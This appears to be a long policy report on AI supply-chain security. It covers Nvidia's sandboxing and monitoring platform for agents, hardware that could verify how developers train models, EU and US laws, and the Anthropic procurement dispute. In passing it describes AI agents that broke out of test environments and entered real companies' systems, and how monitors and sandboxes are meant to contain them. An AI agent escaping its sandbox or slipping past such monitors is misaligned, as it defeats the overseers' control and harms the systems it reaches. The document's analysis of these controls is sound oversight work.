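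Nvidia prefers to supply safety controls along with its hardware. On 28 September 2026 it launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software and a hardware design for keeping AI agents within limits. NVIDIA (2026) says recent incidents in which agents broke out of tests helped persuade it that agents need controls that do not depend on their good behaviour. It compares these controls to a web browser, which made the internet safer by running each page in a closed compartment instead of trusting its code.

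Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* describes three layers. The application layer contains the AI model, its tools and its data. The runtime layer runs the agent and enforces rules on what the agent may access. The infrastructure layer is the processors, network connections and other equipment underneath.

Suppose a company uses an agent to sort customer complaints and wants it to read them but not delete them or reach any other system. The company writes these limits as rules for OpenShell, Nvidia's open-source software for the runtime layer. OpenShell runs the agent in a sandbox and restricts which files and networks it can use, and the same restrictions apply to any code the agent writes and any programs it starts.

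NVIDIA's *OpenShell* explains that each sandbox has a supervisor, a separate program that checks the agent's outgoing requests against the company's rules. The supervisor can let the agent read a complaint but block it from deleting one through the same interface. The agent never holds the real password for the complaints system, because the supervisor adds the password only after approving the request. By default, anything the company has not expressly allowed is forbidden.

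OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check the rules themselves. A company sets an outer boundary, such as "no agent may change payment records", and the prover checks whether any combination of permissions would cross it, giving a specific example if one would. This is useful in a large company, where permissions that look harmless individually may together allow something nobody intended.

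Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a separate Nvidia processor that handles network traffic, so it does not share a processor with the agent it is watching. In one of Nvidia's server designs, BlueField-4 sits on the only path between the agent and its AI model, so Sentry can inspect the agent's requests and the model's replies. Nvidia says Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its boundary.

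A company can use OpenShell without Sentry. OpenShell is free, and Nvidia says others can extend it to processors from Arm and Intel. Sentry is available only on Nvidia's servers for now, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. A developer that wants both kinds of protection therefore has to buy more from Nvidia, which gives Nvidia a commercial reason to present agent safety as a hardware problem.

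### How much the platform has proved

The public evidence for the platform comes mainly from Nvidia and its partners. Nvidia said at launch that more than 100 organisations were working with the technology. Anthropic has connected it to Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents, and SpaceXAI uses it for Grok models and the Cursor coding tool. The partners also include Hugging Face and Irregular, the company behind the misconfigured security tests. Their support suggests that the design is useful, but it is little evidence of how well the platform performs in demanding conditions.

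Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told reporters that Nvidia's agent safety platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach if OpenAI had used it in its early tests, according to Mint's *Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform could stop Hugging Face-style AI hacks* (2026). This is plausible because the models had to get out of their test environment first, and the platform adds barriers there. But OpenAI did not run its existing monitoring system on those tests, and a company can leave Nvidia's monitoring off too.

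HotHardware notes that Nvidia has given few details about what containment within milliseconds means. An independent test could measure how often Sentry stops a forbidden action, how quickly it does so, and how often it interrupts legitimate work. If false alarms keep stopping a company's agents, the company will probably loosen the rules. Outsiders can inspect OpenShell's code, so Nvidia's claims about it are easier to check than those about Sentry.

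HotHardware also noted that AMD, Google, Intel, OpenAI and Meta were not among the launch partners, and attributed this to their competition with Nvidia in chips. Mint, however, lists Intel among the companies helping to develop the platform. HotHardware's explanation has looked weaker since October, when Nvidia presented a larger version of the platform called the OpenShell Reference Architecture. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a combination of hardware and software that helps businesses monitor and control agents.

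In the October announcement, Nvidia named Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Meta and OpenAI among the companies working with the new design. Its main list did not include AMD or Broadcom, though Nvidia said other companies were also working with the design. "Working with" could mean anything from a small trial to daily use, so the list does not show how many of these companies' agents run under Nvidia's controls.

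### Who writes the rules

The organisation that uses an agent decides what the agent may do. Nvidia supplies the tools to enforce those limits, and the policy prover can check whether permissions stay within them but not whether the limits are sensible.

In Irregular's tests, a rule that blocked internet access by default might well have prevented the mistaken connection. But OpenShell would have let the agents contact the real website that matched Irregular's invented company if Irregular's staff had listed it as a permitted target.

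In its description of OpenShell, Nvidia does not say who is liable when the rules are wrong. HotHardware reports that OpenShell has an Apache licence, which generally provides software without a warranty. A company using the free version would therefore find it hard to recover losses from Nvidia, even if a flaw in the software caused them. Buyers of Nvidia's servers may be able to negotiate better terms.

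An AI-generated summary on Nvidia's blog lists shared responsibility among AI labs, businesses and hardware providers as one of the platform's principles. That is a reasonable start, but somebody still has to decide who is responsible for what. In the example of the complaints agent, the company should answer for a rule that mistakenly lets the agent delete records. If the rule was correct and OpenShell failed to enforce it, the software is at fault. To tell which happened, the company needs a reliable log of the rules in force and the agent's requests. Sentry could help, since Nvidia says it produces signed records of agents' activity.

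The browser comparison is also limited because a web page usually needs very little from the computer that displays it, while an agent is useful because it can read mail, change records or spend money. An agent that stays within its permissions can still send a customer harmful advice. Tighter rules would reduce that risk but also make the agent less useful.

The platform also does little about a user who wants to cause harm, because that user writes the rules. Tom's Hardware criticises the launch for this reason, saying that dangerous tools in the hands of malicious people are arguably a greater concern than rogue agents. The platform does not address whether a developer should train a more dangerous model at all. A chip maker that supplies the platform has therefore dealt with one part of safe use, but its customers could still cause serious harm while following their own rules.

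Some critics object to the political argument Nvidia makes alongside the product. Mother Jones, an American magazine, says Nvidia is in effect presenting its proposals as an alternative to regulation, because Huang has called AI oversight an engineering problem that the industry can largely handle without the government. The magazine argues that AI companies' conduct has made self-regulation hard to defend. Tom's Hardware says broad restrictions on AI would probably reduce Nvidia's sales, and reports that Huang says he isn't completely against regulation but considers the recent calls for it a distraction.

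Huang's engineering argument makes regulation easier to defend. If Nvidia is right that OpenShell slows agents down very little, a law requiring such protection wouldn't burden companies much. And if most companies adopt such controls voluntarily, the law would mainly affect those that don't. Mother Jones is right that a voluntary product can't replace a rule that binds careless companies, but that isn't a reason to reject the product.

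### Hardware that could prove how developers use it

OpenShell and Sentry help a company control its own agents. A government or another developer might instead want proof that a company is keeping a promise about how it trains or uses AI. Chip makers could build hardware that provides this proof without revealing the company's secrets to outsiders.

Suppose a developer promises not to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations until an outside evaluator has approved its plans. If an H100 achieves 40% of its top speed in a real training run, the time needed is:

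10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach the limit, so an auditor can rule it out fairly quickly by counting the chips. With 100,000 H100s, the developer could reach the limit in about a month, and the auditor also needs to know what the chips were doing.

Each chip could count its operations and sign the total, much as it signs an attestation report. The total would show how much computation the chip did, but not whether that computation was for training a model or answering users' questions.

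To show what happened during training, the developer could regularly save a copy of the model and give the auditor a hash of each copy. The hashes would commit the developer to a record without revealing the weights. Later, the auditor would choose random stretches of the run, and a protected computer would repeat them with the data the developer declared. If the results match the next saved copies, those parts of the record are probably true. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme like this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

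The auditor needs to repeat only a small part of the run. If a share *f* of the record is false and the auditor checks *k* random stretches by repeating them, the probability of finding at least one false stretch is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 5% of the record false, 60 checks give a probability of about 95%. If the run has 10,000 stretches, repeating 60 of them takes 0.6% of the original computing. But the same calculation on thousands of chips rarely produces exactly the same numbers twice, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept. The method also checks only the runs that the developer declares, so an auditor would also want the chips' operation counts.

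A cloud operator could more easily prove a narrower claim, that it is running an approved model. An evaluator that approves a model could publish a hash of the model's weights. When the operator runs the model with confidential computing, the program could add a hash of the weights it has loaded to the attestation report. Anyone who checks the report could then see whether the operator is running the approved model or a compressed version of it. This method uses functions that current chips have, but it has the same weaknesses as confidential computing.

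| What an outsider wants to know | What could show it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a cluster could train a very large model at all | A count of its chips | Possible now with inspections |
| Whether users get the model that an evaluator approved | An attestation report that includes the hash of the weights | The main parts exist |
| How much computing a training run used | Signed operation counts and repeated samples of the run | Mostly research |
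| Whether a developer followed a rule throughout training | A monitoring processor in a tamper-resistant case | A proposal that needs new hardware |

Researchers made several larger proposals in 2025. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which came out of a workshop for specialists from several fields, O'Gara and colleagues discuss hardware that could report how much computing a training run used, or how and where a developer set up its cluster. They mainly identify open questions and call for more research.

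*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie and colleagues, proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip to monitor how the chip is used, and sealing both in a tamper-resistant case. The design would be open to inspection, and its rules could change over time. The processor could prove that a developer had stayed under a computing limit, or enforce the limit by stopping the chip. Because the design requires physical changes that a software update can't make, it would take years to reach most data centres.

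In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways countries could check each other's compliance. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Using several approaches keeps one hidden flaw from ruining the whole system. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of this technology does not exist yet or still needs serious testing.

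More recent work has concentrated on narrower tasks. The 2026 proposal *5G CATS*, for example, would make a chip prove its location to keep running, but would not check what the chip computes. Nvidia's Sentry comes closer to that because it already produces signed records of what agents do, but those records are meant for the company that runs the agents. To convince an outsider, Nvidia would also have to show that the records are complete and that the company running the agents cannot choose which ones to hand over.

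The most obvious objection is privacy, since records of a training run could reveal trade secrets and records of a model's use could reveal what its users asked. The hardware should therefore prove the claim at issue, such as that a total is below a limit, and reveal nothing else. Cryptography can do this in principle, but the most general methods are still far too slow for a whole frontier training run. Protected hardware is faster, but it makes everyone depend on the company that designed it.

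The cost depends on the method. Repeating 0.6% of a training run costs little, but adding a processor and a sealed case to every chip could be very expensive and make repairs harder. Developers would also lose time whenever the monitoring equipment failed. Until someone builds a full-size system, any estimate of the total cost is mostly guesswork.

If a processor can stop a chip for breaking a computing limit, whoever controls the processor's rules could also misuse it to hold back a competitor or another country's AI industry. Hardware that can only report, not stop a chip, would avoid that danger, though officials could still use its records to monitor lawful work.

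## What do laws and standards require of each party?

Nvidia offers its safety platform voluntarily, and no customer has to use it. Other parts of the supply chain have binding rules, but these cover some companies much better than others. The European Union has separate laws for AI models, hardware and cloud services. The US Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Apart from export controls, American duties come mainly from a few states and from the government's terms for buying technology.

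### Developers under the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act sets the EU's main security duty for frontier developers. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or about a month on 10,000 H100s. Every frontier developer that sells in Europe should expect to be covered.

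These developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

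Article 55 of the EU AI Act makes the developer responsible for protecting a model's "physical infrastructure", even when somebody else owns the data centre. A developer that rents therefore has to get this protection through its contract with the cloud operator. If the contract is weak, the developer could have to answer to the Commission for the security of a building it does not control.

The Act does not define "adequate". A code of practice from July 2025 provides some of the detail, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories set a security goal that names the kinds of attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They keep a record of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in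 transit, and control physical access to the machines. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The code covers suppliers in much less detail than weights. Signatories extend background checks to contractors who can access unreleased weights, and they check training data for signs of tampering. Both measures would help with a data contractor such as Mercor, but they would do little about a malicious software package or a flaw in a chip's firmware. Developers have to decide for themselves what "adequate" protection against those threats means.

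The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the Commission. A developer has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of weights. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement. A short deadline would therefore not have helped during the three months when neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that Claude had entered real companies' systems.

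### Developers under US state law

California's SB 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

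SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with modest defences can comply by describing them honestly and keeping them in place. Publication still has some value because it lets the attorney general enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary statement. But the threat of enforcement also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and kept it for later, the developer might never have to tell California, though it would have five days to tell the European Commission if it had signed the EU code.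 The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would be reportable in California only under another category, such as models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law on verification by providing for independent audits. Those audits would reveal more if the auditor tests the developer's security directly than if it only compares the developer's conduct with its published framework.

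These rules place few duties on the companies that supply AI developers. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 contains no such duty.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal law could replace much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was among the original cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that it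 would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Whether a federal law would improve supply-chain security depends on how its audits compare with the state rules it displaces. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, but no member of Congress has introduced it. Like the chip bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

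### Chips and servers under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for the security of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including components sold separately. AI chips sold in the EU and servers built around them both qualify. A server's builder is its manufacturer, and must exercise due diligence over the chips and software it puts inside.

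The first duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe security incidents have similar early deadlines. The duty includes products sold before September, so it already covers the H100s in European data centres.

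Manufacturers must report only vulnerabilities that a malicious actor has exploited. The Toronto researchers who developed GPUThor attacked their own machines, so their work alone would not require a report. A cloud operator could therefore learn from the news that an attack works while the chip maker still has no duty to report it. Under this rule, authorities get warning of attacks in progress, and other vulnerabilities are left to manufacturers' ordinary security notices.

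The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the security risks of each product, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates throughout its support period, which is normally at least five years. They will also have to keep a software inventory that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

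These rules could make it harder for a chip maker to decide alone which attacks are out of scope. Intel and AMD excluded physical attacks such as TEE.fail from their security promises. From December 2027, manufacturers must consider in their risk assessments how customers will foreseeably use the product. Processor makers market confidential computing to customers who do not trust the operator of the machine, so a regulator could reasonably ask why the operator's technicians are not among the expected attackers. The manufacturer might answer that data centres have guards, and the Act leaves considerable room for that argument.

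It is less clear how strict the checks on AI chips will be. The Act has a stricter category for "important" products, which includes microprocessors and custom chips with security-related functions. Their makers must follow harmonised European standards or have an outside body assess the product. The Act classifies products by their core function. An AI chip stores a factory key and signs attestation reports, but its core function is computation, so it may fall outside this category. The list of important products doesn't name AI chips, so their classification will depend largely on how authorities apply the technical descriptions.

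The Act does not seem to cover chips that never reach the market. If Google installs its own processors in its own European data centres and sells only access to them, it has not supplied anyone with a chip. Nvidia, which sells its chips, would have to meet the Act's requirements for a chip that does the same work.

Developers also count as manufacturers when they distribute software. OpenAI's ChatGPT app for Mac falls under the Act even though it is free to download. If the Axios attack had happened after 11 September, OpenAI might well have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, because the malware could have reached the app's signing certificate. A volunteer who maintains a package without making money from it generally has no such duties, so they fall to the company that builds the package into a product.

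### Liability for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides for compensation, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and treats the software's developer as the manufacturer.

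An injured person can sue the product's manufacturer, as well as the maker of a component if a defect in that component made the product defective. If several companies are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies have to settle among themselves how much each will pay. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a hacker also contributed to the harm, and it can be liable for a defect it could have fixed with a security update. It also cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract. For example, AMD's disclaimers might protect it against claims by a business customer, but not against claims by a person injured by a defective AMD chip.

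An AI chip or a server is plainly a product, but it is harder to say when a chip in a data centre is a component of someone else's AI product. Suppose a faulty chip makes an AI system recommend the wrong dose of a medicine and harms a patient. If the chip is inside a medical device, the patient has a fairly clear claim against the chip's maker. If the developer rents the chip from a cloud operator, a court would have to decide whether a chip in another building is "integrated into, or inter-connected with" the AI system on the developer's behalf. The directive can also treat digital services as components, so the cloud operator might face the same question.

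The directive also does not cover most of the losses in the supply-chain failures of 2025 and 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use purely for work, or the destruction or corruption of private data. Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its servers. The workers whose recorded interviews may have leaked from Mercor would need other laws, such as those on data protection, because copying data does not destroy or corrupt it. A developer whose weights were stolen through a flawed chip would have to rely on its contracts to recover its losses.

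### Cloud operators

In the EU, the main security law for cloud operators is the NIS2 Directive. Member states were supposed to put it into national law by October 2024, but many were late. It covers cloud and data-centre companies above a certain size, including neoclouds. They must manage the risks to their systems, warn authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident and follow up within 72 hours. Fines for the largest operators can reach at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

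As part of supply-chain security, NIS2 requires an operator to consider the vulnerabilities of each direct supplier and the quality of its products and security practices. This requirement doesn't cover more distant companies, such as one that wrote firmware for the server builder.

The NIS2 directive protects the operator's services and the customers who depend on them, but it does not require the operator to check whether a customer is training a dangerous model. The United States has no equivalent general security law for cloud operators, and its export rules do not require operators to ask about a customer's safety practices.

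### Written agreements under Article 25

Most of these laws deal with each company separately. Article 25 of the AI Act covers relations between companies, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. The provider of such a system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

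Suppose a recruitment firm uses an OpenAI model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm is the provider and must show, among other things, that its system resists poisoned data and tampering with pretrained components. It can't test all of that from outside OpenAI, so its agreement with OpenAI should specify what OpenAI will disclose and how quickly it will report a breach. A separate rule, already in force, requires OpenAI to document its models' capabilities and limits for businesses that build on them.

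Article 25 also covers a business that turns an ordinary chatbot into a high-risk system. That business becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate with the new provider, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid much of this responsibility with a sentence in its terms of use, but it then loses customers who need its help.

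People who publish free, open-source components do not need to sign agreements, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. This spares volunteers a burden they could not carry, but it also exempts packages such as Axios and LiteLLM, which attackers have actually used. It is also unclear whether the article covers hardware. The Act's introductory text mentions suppliers that train, test or integrate models. "Services" and "components" could include a rented server or the chip inside it, but a chip maker would probably argue that a general-purpose processor is too remote from the finished system.

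No company has to comply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, enforcement may be uneven. The Act's schedule of standard fines, as adopted in 2024, does not list Article 25, so the penalty for a supplier that refuses to sign depends on national law.

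### American standards and who must follow them

US agencies have written a good deal of guidance that would fill gaps in these laws, but most companies don't have to follow it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general guide to managing supply-chain risk and a set of secure development practices for generative AI. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its widely used cybersecurity framework to AI systems. It has also been adapting its catalogue of security controls to different uses of AI.

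An August 2025 draft from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a hash for each component to the minimum contents of a software inventory. A developer could use the hash to spot a tampered copy that has the right name and version number.

Federal agencies have to follow NIST's catalogue of controls for their own systems, and cloud companies that want to sell to them have to meet requirements based on it. Everyone else has to follow the controls only if a contract requires it. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a general requirement that the government's software suppliers attest that they follow secure development practices, and left each agency to decide what to ask for. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, by contrast, directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, including requirements on supply-chain risks.

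Government purchasing can therefore have some of the effect of regulation, since a developer that secures its systems for one large customer has little reason not to do so for all of them. The Defense Department, for example, granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received one of the highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified government data. The department excluded Anthropic in 2026 for a reason unrelated to these approvals.

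### "Supply-chain risk" and the Anthropic dispute

In US procurement law, "supply-chain risk" is a finding that lets the government keep a supplier out of its contracts. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, made that finding about Anthropic in March 2026 after a disagreement over contract terms.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute over military use of Claude. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on that use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions existed only as written terms, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used its model. On 24 February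 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The department then made formal findings under two laws. It ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in the department's work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

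The two laws define supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10, a military procurement law, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers "any person", and its list of harmful acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic had to challenge the findings in separate courts, so this difference in wording led to opposite results.

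On 27 August, the California court struck down the finding under Section 3252, ruling that Anthropic did not meet the definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government's views on military AI. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and had backed away from a claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to delivered models. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the California court's injunction is permanent.

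On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA finding by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude under the law by training it not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

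Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so requires subversion or deception. Otherwise, she warned, the government could apply the label to any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

The two courts also disagree about the facts. The California judge found retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The Washington majority found no causal connection between those statements and the exclusion, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. It also accepted the department's view that a clean break was more practical than reviewing each use of Claude separately.

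The government's case has some merit because an honest refusal can leave a military unit without a function it was counting on. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, which objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a critical system. But the department could have dealt with that risk by buying a different model, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The FASCSA finding goes further by also affecting the department's other suppliers.

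Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, considers this one more likely to succeed because of the dissent and the conflicting ruling in California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, also thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

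The FASCSA finding remains in force. A contractor whose contract contains the relevant clauses may have to find out where it uses Claude for government work, report that use, and stop if the department tells it to. The ban covers use "as part of the performance of the contract", and National Law Review points out that the scope of this phrase is uncertain. It may or may not include a company-wide personnel system that runs on Claude. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole.

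The majority's reading could affect much more than AI models. National Law Review warns that a software company could qualify as a supply-chain risk because it can cut off a customer that does not pay, or because it can send updates. A chip maker that can withdraw the certificates its chips need for attestation has comparable power over its customers. The ruling does not concern chips, and officials would still have to justify a finding against a chip maker, but they could use the ruling's wording as a starting point.

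This legal meaning also blurs the difference between protecting AI systems and protecting people from them. Anthropic presented its two restrictions as safeguards against harm to others, but the department treated them as a defect in a product it had bought. A developer that builds limits into its model to protect the public now has to consider that one of its largest potential customers may legally exclude it for doing so.

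### The White House Accord

The most recent American text on safety at frontier developers, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no legal force. Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

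The one-page accord has four layers. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. If the signatories follow through, the second and third layers could catch failures like OpenAI's decision not to run its monitoring system on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

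Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose a reviewer and a standard that suit it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which lawmakers could later adopt.

The accord covers companies that develop and deploy frontier models, and Nvidia, which signed it, makes AI models as well as chips. The accord's four layers concern a company's own systems, so they do not commit Nvidia to anything about the developers that buy its hardware. The chief executives of AMD and Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, so the accord leaves out Nvidia's main competitor and two of the largest cloud operators.

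### Duties and gaps

The table leaves out export controls. A dash means that none of the laws and standards above fills that place.

| Party | Duty | Source | Date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Secure the model and its physical infrastructure | EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | European Commission |
| Frontier developer | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security | California SB 53 | January 2026 | State attorney general |
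| Frontier developer | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | State attorney general |
| Frontier developer | Undergo independent audits nationwide | FRONTIER Act, a bill | — | — |
| Frontier developer | Use internal, outside and board-level checks | White House Accord | September 2026 | — |
| Chip maker or server builder | Report exploited vulnerabilities | EU Cyber Resilience Act | September 2026 | National authorities |
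| Chip maker or server builder | Design securely, supply updates and keep a software inventory | EU Cyber Resilience Act | December 2027 | National authorities |
| Maker of a product, component or software | Compensate people harmed by defects | EU Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Courts |
| Chip maker | Check how safely customers develop AI | — | — | — |
| Foundry | Prove that it built a chip design unaltered | — | — | — |
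| Cloud operator | Manage security risks, including direct suppliers | EU NIS2 Directive | National laws due October 2024 | National authorities |
| Cloud operator | Check how safely customers develop AI | — | — | — |
| Supplier to a high-risk AI system | Agree in writing on information and access | EU AI Act, Article 25 | December 2027 or August 2028 | National authorities |
| Volunteer who maintains a free package | Secure the package | — | — | — |
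| Outside evaluator | Keep tests away from real systems | — | — | — |
| US defence contractor | Report or remove products the government has excluded | FASCSA and contract clauses | When the contract includes them | Defense Department |

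## How should responsibility be divided where the rules leave it open?

No law requires a foundry to prove that it built a chip as designed, or an outside evaluator to keep its tests away from real systems. Even where laws apply, they often leave open how a chip maker, a cloud operator and a developer should share a loss that each of them could have prevented. The companies can settle this beforehand in their contracts, or a court may have to settle it afterwards, but either way they need a reason for holding one company more responsible than another.

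### Control, knowledge, cost and profit

The cloud industry mostly assigns responsibility by control. When companies first moved their systems to the cloud, they were unsure who would be liable for a breach, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026). The industry settled on a shared responsibility model, in which the operator is usually responsible for its machines and the customer for what it puts on them. A customer that rents bare machines controls more than one that rents a finished application, so it is responsible for more. Assigning responsibility this way is harder when two companies each control part of the same component.

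Responsibility can also depend on what a company knows. Under negligence law, a company is usually liable only for harm it could have foreseen, and a manufacturer that learns of a danger in its product may have to warn its customers. This principle covers a company that has no access to a machine but knows something about it that the owner doesn't. Courts also consider what a company should have known, because otherwise companies would have a reason not to look for flaws.

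The economics of accident law looks instead for the lowest cost of prevention. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. The American judge Learned Hand had expressed a related test as a formula in 1947. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution and

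B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the size of the loss.

A fourth principle is that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the harm it causes. This is part of the reason employers are liable for harm their employees do at work. Companies held liable under this principle can usually afford to pay, but it is a poor guide to who should take which precaution, because a company can earn a lot from a product without being able to prevent its misuse.

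### A patch that came too late

Suppose a developer rents 2,000 AI chips from a small neocloud at $3 per chip per hour. A researcher privately tells the chip maker about a firmware flaw that lets an attacker on the data centre's network read the chips' memory. The flaw is in a diagnostic feature that the developer never uses and could switch off in a minute. The chip maker takes six weeks to write a patch and tells nobody else in the meantime.

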